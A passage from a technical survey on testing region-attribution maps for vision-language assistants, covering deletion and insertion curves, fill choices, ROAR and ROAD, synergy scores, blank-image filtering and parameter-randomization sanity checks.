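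This can distort both curves. In deletion, the score may stay high even when the answer depends on the racket, because the tokens for the hand and the court still carry information about the racket. In insertion, the score may rise too early, because each restored token already contains context from the full image. The racket's own token also holds information from elsewhere in the image, so if the score falls when that token is dropped, the racket's pixels aren't necessarily the reason.

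*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) deals with a simpler form of this mixing in a video classifier, where a convolution blends each token with a few preceding ones. It redistributes each position's score according to the convolution's weights. This correction is harder to apply to an assistant's encoder, because attention can link all patches and the attention weights change with every image. A tester can still check for leftover evidence by hiding the same patches in two ways, once by changing their pixels and once by removing their tokens. If the score falls much further when the pixels change, the tokens that remain after removal may still carry the evidence, although the fill may explain part of the gap.

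A study can use both routes for different purposes. Yuan and colleagues blur pixels and encode the image again to draw their deletion and insertion curves. They replace all the image's tokens with the embedding of a padding token to estimate how much the image contributes as a whole. Leftover image information matters less with this replacement because no visual token remains to carry it, though a long run of padding is also an unusual input. For Qwen3-VL, the replacement must also cover the image features that enter the decoder's first layers, or the model still receives part of the image.

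### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem by making masked images familiar to the network. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), starts with a map for every training and test image. It replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour and trains a new network from scratch on the masked images. If the new network's accuracy falls sharply, the map has identified pixels with information that the network can't recover from the others.

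They demonstrated the benefit of retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

On photographs, three gradient methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

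ROAR's basic weakness is that it tests a retrained network, while the map explains the original one. The retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored, as well as the outlines of the masks. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) to reduce the information leaked by the mask outlines and to avoid retraining. ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise to make the filled pixels harder to recognize.

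Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed fill and 0.58 with ROAD's fill. Retraining also made little difference to the ranking when ROAD's fill was used. With the most relevant pixels removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 under the fixed fill. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

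ROAD is a sensible fill to try on assistants, but these figures come from small images with scattered pixels removed. Its interpolation fills a large connected hole with a smooth patch that resembles strong blur. ROAD also has no counterpart for words, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, so a test that removes image and text together needs another fill for the text.

The results of both procedures may also depend on how smooth a map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) smoothed one method's maps before running ROAR, and that method's result improved to about the level of two methods with naturally smoother maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD.

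Retraining is impractical for assistants mainly because it takes so much computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels on three datasets with five runs each, which required training 1,350 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed only 120 runs per dataset and still found ImageNet too computationally demanding. For an assistant, each run would require computing a map for every training answer and then training billions of weights. The retrained assistant could also learn to answer from the question alone once the image was uninformative, and its accuracy would then be a poor measure of the map.

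Jain and colleagues tried a variant that needs less compute. They trained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches removed, which greatly reduced the bias. A single such training run could be used for every map, and random masks contain no information about the image. But the retrained assistant would still differ from the one in use.

### How the fill changes the order of methods

Changing the fill can move an explanation method from first place to last. Blücher and colleagues compared integrated gradients, relevance propagation and plain gradients on an image classifier. When they removed the most influential regions first, integrated gradients ranked first if the holes were filled with content from random training images, but last if they were filled by a diffusion model. When they removed the least influential regions first, it ranked last with the training-image fill and first with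 the diffusion fill.

Their remedy is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which Ky and colleagues use for assistants. It gave consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill, region type and model. SRG is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so a penalty that lowers both equally cancels out. This happens if a harsh fill lowers the score by an amount that depends only on how much of the image is hidden, because deletion and insertion hide the same amounts in opposite order. In the earlier four-region example, a penalty of 0.10 at each of the three intermediate steps lowers the best order's deletion area from 0.4325 to 0.3575 and its insertion area from 0.7725 to 0.6975. Deletion now looks better and insertion looks worse, but SRG remains 0.34.

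The penalty doesn't cancel if it also depends on where the holes are or on whether they are compact or scattered.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

A network may compute its answer differently when an image is partly masked, even if the answer stays the same. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. To show that it happens, they built EQO, a method that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion curve. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, EQO's area under the insertion curve was 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but its maps were scattered fragments.

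They then looked inside the network. For each intact image, they switched off channels in a late layer, always choosing the one that hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the original class had fallen by half. They kept these channels off while they repeated the insertion test, and computed

ρ = insertion area with the channels off / normal insertion area

A high ρ means that the insertion score barely depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. On ResNet-50, ρ was 0.822 for EQO and between 0.382 and 0.458 for the other methods in the main comparison. On a second network, VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed the score of any method.

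A second test started from an entirely black image. EQO blends the image with a fill, here the mean colour, so its mask can create patterns in shades between black and that colour. The six networks tested assigned the final image to the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of trials.

SRG doesn't detect this failure. EQO's deletion area on ResNet-50 was the worst in the comparison, at 0.207, but subtracting it from the insertion area still leaves 0.642, compared with 0.424 for Grad-CAM. Changing the fill doesn't remove the problem either. With both constant and blur fills, EQO scored much better on insertion than a version constrained to stay close to the network's original activations.

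These experiments all used image classifiers, and the evidence from ρ is weaker for transformers. On the vision transformer DeiT-Small, a token-based version of ρ was nearly the same for EQO (0.453) as for AttnLRP (0.467), which doesn't optimize the curve. The black-image test still exposed EQO on this model. For assistants, the finding is mainly a warning about methods such as iGOS++ that search for a mask with a good curve. A tester can run these methods on a blank image and check whether the mask alone produces the answer.

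### A procedure for choosing and checking fills

No single fill is safe, so the practical course is to check whether a result depends on it. *AnswerMap* (2026), for example, reports nearly the same deletion results for grey and blur. A reasonable procedure for assistants is:

1. Choose at least two fills with different weaknesses, such as the mean colour, which looks unnatural, and strong blur, which may leave traces. Use the same fill for deletion and insertion, and encode the altered image again each time.
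2. For every map, also hide a region of the same size and shape at several random positions under each fill. The shape matters because *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in deletion curves to isolated pixels.
3. Subtract the average effect of the random regions from the effect of the map's region.
4. Rank the methods separately under each fill, and report whether the order survives.

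Suppose hiding a random region lowers the margin between "Yes" and "No" by 1.4 with a grey fill and by 0.2 with blur. Hiding map P's region lowers it by 2.0 with grey and 0.9 with blur, and hiding map Q's region lowers it by 2.2 and 0.6. After subtracting the drop for the random region, P scores 0.6 with grey and 0.7 with blur, while Q scores 0.8 and 0.4. Both maps beat the random region under both fills, but Q scores higher with grey and P scores higher with blur, so there is no reason to prefer either map on this test.

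## Questions the model can answer without the image

Changing the fill doesn't fix a deletion test if the model can answer the question without the image. An assistant asked "What colour is a ripe banana?" can answer from the words alone, and will probably give the same answer no matter which part of the image a tester hides. Ky and colleagues argue that such questions make deletion and insertion curves unreliable for assistants, and they propose a score that measures what image and text contribute together. Their criticism of the curves is sound, but their score has a serious weakness when image and text carry the same evidence.

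### A flat curve for every map

Ky and colleagues start from an extreme case, a model that can answer with full confidence from either the image or the text alone. As long as the question T stays intact, the target score is 1 whatever happens to the image:

f(I ∖ I_k, T) = f(I_∅ ∪ I_k, T) = 1 for every k

Both areas are then 1, which is the worst possible score for deletion and the best for insertion. A map of exactly the right region and a random order of patches both get these scores, so both have an SRG of 1 − 1 = 0.

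Every map gets the same result on these questions, so the curves don't favour bad maps over good ones. But a deletion area near 1, read by itself, can be mistaken for evidence against the map. Including these questions in an average also shrinks the difference between methods. Suppose 60% of a benchmark's questions have flat curves at 1, and two methods have deletion areas of 0.3 and 0.5 on the rest. Their overall averages are 0.72 and 0.80, so the gap is 0.08 instead of 0.20.

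Ky and colleagues attribute the nearly flat deletion curve for a box around the tennis racket to the text. But the question "Is there a tennis racket?" doesn't indicate whether the photograph contains one, and the court and the player may also support "Yes". The last point of the curve, where the whole image is gone, helps to distinguish the two explanations. "Yes" stays likely there if the model relies on the text, but becomes less likely if it relies on the rest of the scene.

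In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on 149 questions from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The object was present in all 149. The average probability of "Yes" was 0.93 with the original image, 0.77 with the object's own pixels blacked out, 0.61 with the whole box around the object blacked out, and 0.47 with an entirely black image. The models were close to undecided from the text alone, so most of the support for "Yes" that remained after the object's pixels were blacked out came from the rest of the picture, possibly including the object's outline. The racket curve may well be flat for the same reason.

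### How often the text is enough

On POPE, Lan and colleagues removed a random 75% of the visual tokens before the decoder, and the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of their visual tokens removed than with all of them. They suggest three possible causes: the tokens may duplicate each other, coarse visual information may be enough for the benchmark, or the language model may supply the answer.

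Their later experiments suggest that the third cause is not the full explanation. With a black image, six of the seven models scored 50% or 51% on POPE, which is chance, and the seventh scored 57%. The small loss from dropping tokens is also partly due to the method. The encoder had already mixed information between patches, and a random quarter of the tokens still includes parts of most large objects. When the same researchers instead blacked out one connected area covering three quarters of the pixels, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%.

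Other benchmarks depend on the image much less. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models the questions from six visual benchmarks without providing the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, though that figure includes lucky guesses, which matter a lot in multiple choice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 was right 48% of the time without the images and 76% with them. Guessing would give 25%, so the model still got a good deal of help from the text.

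The share varies widely between question sets:

- In ten domains ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found that at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. The accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another.
- *HumanVQA* (2026) reports accuracies of 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. One of the models, GPT-6-Luna, went from 54.3% to 88.4%.
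- The questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) do need the picture. Open models answered its basic questions correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% without.

Accuracy without the image only roughly predicts the shape of a deletion curve. A model may choose the right option with a probability of 0.4 from the text alone and 0.99 with the image. Its answer is the same, but the probability differs enough that the curve can still separate good maps from bad ones.

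### Rankings by patches and rankings by words

To show that the problem affects real comparisons, Ky and colleagues tested eight explanation methods and a random ranking on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model, using the datasets RePOPE, CV-Bench and MMStar. All the methods score question words as well as image patches, so each could be tested twice. The image test blurred patches and left the question intact, while the text test replaced question words with a padding token and left the image intact. Both tests used SRG.

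They then compared the two rankings of methods with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Overall it was −0.06, which means that 17 of the 36 pairs formed by the nine entries were in the same order and 19 were in the opposite order. Tau was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar. The paper calls this an "evaluation collapse" and attributes it to redundancy between image and text.

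A simpler explanation is that a method can rank patches well and words badly. The two tasks involve different inputs and often different parts of the network. For LLaVA-1.5, attention rollout's image SRG was positive on both RePOPE and CV-Bench, but its text SRG was 0.531 on RePOPE and −0.224 on CV-Bench. Rollout may simply be erratic on words. If skill at one task barely predicts skill at the other, tau will be near zero even when both tests work perfectly.

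Some of the disagreement is also noise, since the image SRGs for Qwen2.5-VL were all close to zero. In the text test on RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5, the random ranking of words had an average SRG of −0.633, although a freshly drawn random order should average zero. This is possibly because the program reused a single random order. RePOPE's questions nearly all have the same form, so a fixed order would keep removing the same words first.

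A more direct test would group the questions by how much the score changes when the image is blank. If redundancy causes the disagreement, the two rankings should disagree mainly on questions where the score barely changes. Comparing datasets gives weaker evidence. Tau is higher on MMStar, whose questions depend more on the image, but with only nine entries neither 0.22 (p = 0.48) nor 0.50 (p = 0.08) is clearly different from zero. The case against the curves therefore relies mainly on the flat-curve argument, which doesn't depend on the rankings disagreeing.

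### A score for joint effects

The proposed replacement measures how much a group of patches P and a group of words W depend on each other. Let v be the target score when only the listed features are visible. Adding P raises the score by v(P, W) − v(W) if the words are visible, and by v(P) − v(∅) if they are hidden. The difference between these two effects is

Δ = v(P, W) − v(P) − v(W) + v(∅)

Game theorists call this four-term difference a Harsanyi dividend. It is positive when each group makes the other more useful, zero when their effects simply add up, and negative when they overlap.

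Ky and colleagues compute it for the top-ranked fraction k of the patches and the top-ranked fraction k of the words, in two settings. The deletion version starts with everything visible and hides the top features:

S_del(k) = f(I ∖ I_k, T ∖ T_k) − f(I ∖ I_k, T) − f(I, T ∖ T_k) + f(I, T)

The insertion version starts with everything hidden and restores them. Here I_k and T_k stand for an otherwise emptied image and question:

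S_ins(k) = f(I_k, T_k) − f(I_k, T_∅) − f(I_∅, T_k) + f(I_∅, T_∅)

The final synergy score is the average of the areas under the two curves:

F = ½ · ∫₀¹ [S_del(k) + S_ins(k)] dk

Two toy models show how this score behaves. In both, only one patch and one word affect the answer. The first model gives the answer only if it has both the patch and the word, while the second gives it if it has either.

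| Visible evidence | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and word | 1 | 1 |
| Patch only | 0 | 1 |
| Word only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Four-term difference | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

Suppose a map correctly ranks the patch and the word first. For the model that needs both, S_del = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 and S_ins = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 from the first step on, so F is about 1. For the model that needs only one of them, S_del = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 and S_ins = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so F is about −1.

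Suppose a map ranks both pieces of evidence last. Until the final step, deletion removes only irrelevant features, so S_del = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for both models. Insertion restores only irrelevant features, so S_ins = 0 as well, and F is about 0.

A random order falls in between. The difference stays at zero until the order reaches both the patch and the word. If that happens after a fraction a of the features, F is 1 − a for the first model and −(1 − a) for the second. For random orders, a averages 2/3.

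| Order of the features | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | about 1 | about −1 |
| Random | 1/3 on average | −1/3 on average |
| Evidence last | about 0 | about 0 |

When either source is enough, the synergy score ranks the maps in the wrong order. It scores the correct map lowest, a random map higher, and a map that avoids all the evidence highest. Deletion and insertion are less misleading because they give all three the same result. The paper states that the synergy score mitigates the problems caused by redundancy, but these formulas show that it makes them worse in this case.

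The banana question is different because the text alone is enough to answer it, but the image alone isn't. If only the word matters, then Δ = 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, and every map scores zero. Like deletion, the synergy score can't separate good maps from bad ones on such a question.

Strongly negative scores should be uncommon in ordinary question answering, because Ky and colleagues hide the words of the question, and a model can't infer from a picture of a racket that someone asked about rackets. Overlap is more likely when the prompt contains separate evidence, as in Agarwal's example of a chest X-ray with a patient's notes. If the X-ray and the notes are each enough to diagnose pneumonia, a map that correctly marks the evidence in both has an S_del of about −1, while a map that marks a blank corner of the X-ray and the date on the notes has an S_del of 0.

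Agarwal had already proposed that explanations should have "synergistic faithfulness", meaning that they should capture the predictive power a model gains from combining its inputs. That is reasonable, but a faithful map must also show any overlapping evidence the model uses. The four-term difference measures only the gain from combining inputs.

Ky and colleagues picked three datasets whose creators had tried to suppress answers based on text alone. Most of the questions should therefore need both the image and the text, and the average scores in the benchmark are all positive, as expected. This makes the ranking more credible for such questions, but it also means that the benchmark hardly tests the score on the redundant questions that motivated it.

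### The benchmark results

The table gives the synergy scores averaged over the three models. The standard deviations describe the spread between individual results. Input × gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the target score with respect to that input.

| Method | CV-Bench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.13 |
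| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
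| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.10 |

The three methods that build on attention or relevance propagation score highest, and the two designed for generated text score barely above random. Ky and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the method from those of the assistant, the dataset and the individual question. The estimated advantage over random is 0.029 for AttnLRP, 0.028 for rollout, and 0.008 each for TAM and LLaVA-CAM. With thousands of questions, even the smallest advantage is statistically significant.

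The differences are still small. AttnLRP's lead over random is less than a quarter of the standard deviation, so it is little help in deciding which map to trust for a single question. The ranking of the methods also changes with the dataset. Gradient-weighted rollout is first on CV-Bench and MMStar but sixth of the eight methods on RePOPE.

The assistant affects the score far more than the method does. On MMStar, a random ranking scored 0.172 with InternVL, while AttnLRP scored 0.079 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.057 with LLaVA-1.5. This can happen because, in the toy models, even a random order earns a third of the maximum score when a question needs both image and text. A synergy score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the random score for the same assistant and dataset.

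The paper validates the score against the Shapley interaction index, which averages the four-term difference over every possible set S of other visible features:

Φ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ(S)

Here n is the number of features, or "players". S_del and S_ins use only the two extremes, where all the other features are visible or none are. Computing Φ for some 2,000 patches and words is impossible, so Ky and colleagues reduced each case to eight players. One was the set of top-ranked patches, and another was the set of top-ranked words. The other six each combined some of the remaining patches and words. Eight players have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, few enough to compute them all. On 200 examples, the rank correlation between the synergy score and the index was 0.92. On one graphics processor, the score took 11 seconds per example and the index took 281.

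This shows that the score approximates the index well, but not that either measures faithfulness, since both are built from the same four-term difference. For the toy model that can answer from either source alone, Δ(S) is −1 in every context, so the exact index also gives the correct map a value of −1.

### Scoring a blank image first

A simpler safeguard is to find the questions where the image hardly matters and keep them out of the comparison:

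1. Record the assistant's answer a to the intact image and its log-probability.
2. Replace the whole image with the fill, leave the prompt unchanged, and rescore the same answer by teacher forcing.
3. Compute g = log p(a | I, T) − log p(a | I_∅, T).
4. Set the question aside if g is below a threshold chosen in advance, and report how many questions this removes.

The check takes one extra pass through the model. A complete deletion curve already includes that pass as its last point, so a tester who has drawn the curves doesn't need to run it again.

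Xing and colleagues used this comparison, with a blurred image, before testing their maps. For LLaVA-1.5, the probability of the answer fell by less than 30% on 25.3% of MMVP questions, 8.9% of CV-Bench questions and 7.5% of MMStar questions. They kept only questions where the image made a clear difference for all three of their models, which left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. MMStar and CV-Bench are also in the synergy benchmark, where Ky and colleagues used every question. These percentages don't apply directly to that benchmark, because Xing and colleagues had made the questions open-ended by removing the answer options. Requiring all three models to depend on the image is also stricter than necessary for a test of one model.

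The threshold has to suit the type of answer. In a 20-token sentence, a 2% fall in each token's probability lowers the joint probability by 33%, so a long answer can pass the check through small drifts alone. For a yes-or-no answer, the threshold can be too strict. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 1 to 0.5, the model no longer favors either answer, yet g is only 0.69, and a rule that requires a 70% fall (g = 1.20) would discard the question. The margin between "Yes" and "No" is a better score here because it falls to zero when the two are equally likely.

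The check should use this score and not just whether the answer changes. When Lan and colleagues gave seven models a black image and allowed "unknown" as a third answer, six of them almost never answered "Yes" to a POPE question. A correct "No" would therefore usually stay "No" without the image, even if the model's confidence in it fell sharply.

Filtering by correctness also discards questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which left only 23–26% of three benchmarks. On questions with five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right 49% of the time, so luck could account for a large part of the loss. *HumanVQA* filters less strictly, repeating its analysis for each model on only the questions that model missed without the image.

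The prompt shouldn't mention that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried when they told the model there was no image and asked it to guess. A test with that prompt would underestimate how much the text contributes in normal use.

Ahmed and colleagues train assistants to decline when the image is blank or belongs to another question, which pushes the probability of any ordinary answer towards zero. For these models, the check would show a large effect on every question, including the one about bananas, and deletion curves might fall only because the model had started to refuse. Comparing the probabilities of possible answers, such as "yellow" and "green", only with each other should reduce this problem, since a refusal lowers all of them.

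The check can miss a question where the image matters, even when it works well. If one region supports the answer and another opposes it equally strongly, the blank image and the full one give the same score. A curve that moves in the middle and returns to its starting level suggests this, though a strange fill can produce the same shape. Such questions are worth checking more closely before a tester discards them.

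For the questions that are still set aside, a faithful map should be close to zero everywhere, because no region had much effect. Deletion, insertion and the synergy score use only the order of the regions, so a tester has to check the size of the map's values separately.

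## Randomizing weights, images and questions

Unlike deletion and insertion, which alter the image, the parameter randomization test alters the model. The tester replaces the model's weights with random ones, draws the region map again for the same image, and compares it with the original map. The test needs no fill because the image stays intact. If the map doesn't change, it fails the test, even if it looks sensible.

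*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for image classifiers. The paper illustrates the problem with an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no model and no training data, but its output looks very similar to the maps of some explanation methods. Someone who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in a photograph will easily mistake the bird's outline for an explanation.

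### The parameter randomization test

The test has three versions:

- Full randomization replaces all the weights at once.
- Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works down to the input, and each randomized layer stays random. On Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps.
- Single-layer randomization replaces one layer and leaves the others as trained.

After each step, Adebayo and colleagues compared the new map with the original using four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) to compare the directions of edges.

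The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed on any network or dataset, even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation, also failed.

The result for integrated gradients and input × gradient depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The bird remained visible after many steps of the cascade, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply something like a gradient by the input, so a pixel near zero gets a score near zero whatever the gradient is, and a bright pixel usually gets a large one. When the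 signs are ignored, two random gradients can therefore produce similar pictures of the same bird.

A random network can also draw outlines without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter w. It applies the filter everywhere, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km, with k and m running from −1 to 1

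where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, a is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of an object the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. The outline appears even if w is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also includes a test that randomizes the training labels. A second network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and its maps were compared with those of a normally trained network. Gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Applying this test to an assistant would require a second training run with shuffled answers, which is rarely practical.

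### Whether a failure depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images in the original tests made it too easy for a method to fail. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because nothing else is there. The maps for the two networks can then agree even if the method depends on the weights. Many ImageNet photographs similarly show one centred object.

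They describe this as confounding, because the choice of task affects both the trained model and the images used to test it. Their corrected comparison averages over the tasks t that image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] · P(t | x)

Here S is the map, M_t is a model trained on task t and M′ is a random model. A method depends on the model if this difference is clearly non-zero.

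To test this, they built tasks for which a trained network's maps should highlight different regions from those of a network with random weights. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether a digit was cut. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. A third task joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from one group of classes determined the label. With both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, the trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object, while the random network's maps covered both objects.

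This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the learned weights. The method is still unreliable for ordinary photographs, where it produces nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. The evidence is also limited to example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye. Because both methods they tested passed, they conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods when the tasks are well chosen.

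### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the classifiers' predictions fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients. The order was roughly reversed on the randomization test.

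They offer two explanations. The first is that a cascade leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. At any step before the last, the model has the form

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the lower part with its trained weights and g is the randomized upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, then f can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. In their example with the classifier VGG-16, a lake and some grass had little relevance in both maps, while the outline of a fish and a golf flag stood out in both.

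Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups in φ have the same number of activations, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. If random weights with mean zero combine them, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output than the stronger group.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more information. Randomizing one late layer of ResNet-34 left its scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones and hardly changed the relevance map. The map's small change was appropriate because the model's output had also changed little.

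Their second explanation concerns noise. For two patches A and B at the same place in two maps, SSIM is

SSIM = [ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] · [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

with means μ, variances σ², covariance σ_AB and two small constants. Random noise has an expected covariance of zero with everything, which reduces the second factor to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), a number close to zero. A map of pure noise therefore gets one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so their good results may partly come from this.

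These arguments are convincing about rankings, but a map still fails the test if it stays the same after full randomization has completely changed the model's output. Binder and colleagues accept the basic principle and recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes meant to repair the test. The first averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing, to reduce the effect of noise in the map. The second randomizes the whole model and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, assuming that a random model should produce a more disordered map. Because the second version doesn't compare two maps, it avoids the bias in SSIM, but a complexity score that ignores location can't detect when a map moves to a different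 object and keeps the same distribution of values.

### The similarity measure can decide the verdict

A map can pass on one measure and fail on another. In the original study, Grad-CAM counted as a pass although its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two guided methods that failed. Two studies from 2026 show the problem more clearly.

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested a small transformer for medical images with about 250,000 weights. The model computes class evidence for each of 196 patches, which gives it a built-in map. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the old and new maps of six methods on 28 images, using two measures. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two maps, treated as vectors. Top-10% overlap is the share of the highest-ranked tenth of patches that both maps have in common.

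| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in map barely changed by cosine similarity, but its top-10% overlap was close to the 10% expected on average from two unrelated rankings. Cosine similarity stayed high because the map's scores are all positive and fairly even. For example, the maps (1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) rank four patches in opposite order, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. RISE is especially prone to this problem because its map is nearly uniform if a random model gives nearly the same score to every masked image.

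The table doesn't support Angelakis's description of integrated gradients as the most clearly weight-sensitive method on every measure, because the method's top-10% overlap, 0.225, is the second highest of the six. With 28 images per method, the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained network into two networks with non-negative weights whose difference gives the original output. SplitLRP applies relevance propagation to this pair. When they randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, SplitLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.999 to 1.000 with the originals, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. DeepLift, an older propagation method, had a rank correlation of 0.274 and an SSIM of 0.716. SplitLRP therefore appears to depend more on those layers than DeepLift does when measured by SSIM, but less when measured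 by rank correlation.

Rank correlation is a better measure than SSIM here because deletion curves and most readers use the order of a map's scores. Squaring every score in a positive map changes its contrast, and therefore its SSIM, but not which region ranks first. Zimmermann and Loho also treat SplitLRP as largely insensitive to these layers. They attribute this to the non-negative weights, which limit how much changes near the output affect scores closer to the input. They left VGG-16's earlier layers as trained, so the result doesn't show how the maps would respond to full randomization.

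For an assistant with 576 visual tokens, top-10% overlap and signed rank correlation are a reasonable pair of measures for comparing maps. The top tenth contains 58 tokens, and two random rankings would share about 5.8 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Real maps are smoother than random rankings, so their overlap varies more. Comparing the maps of unrelated images gives a more realistic chance level.

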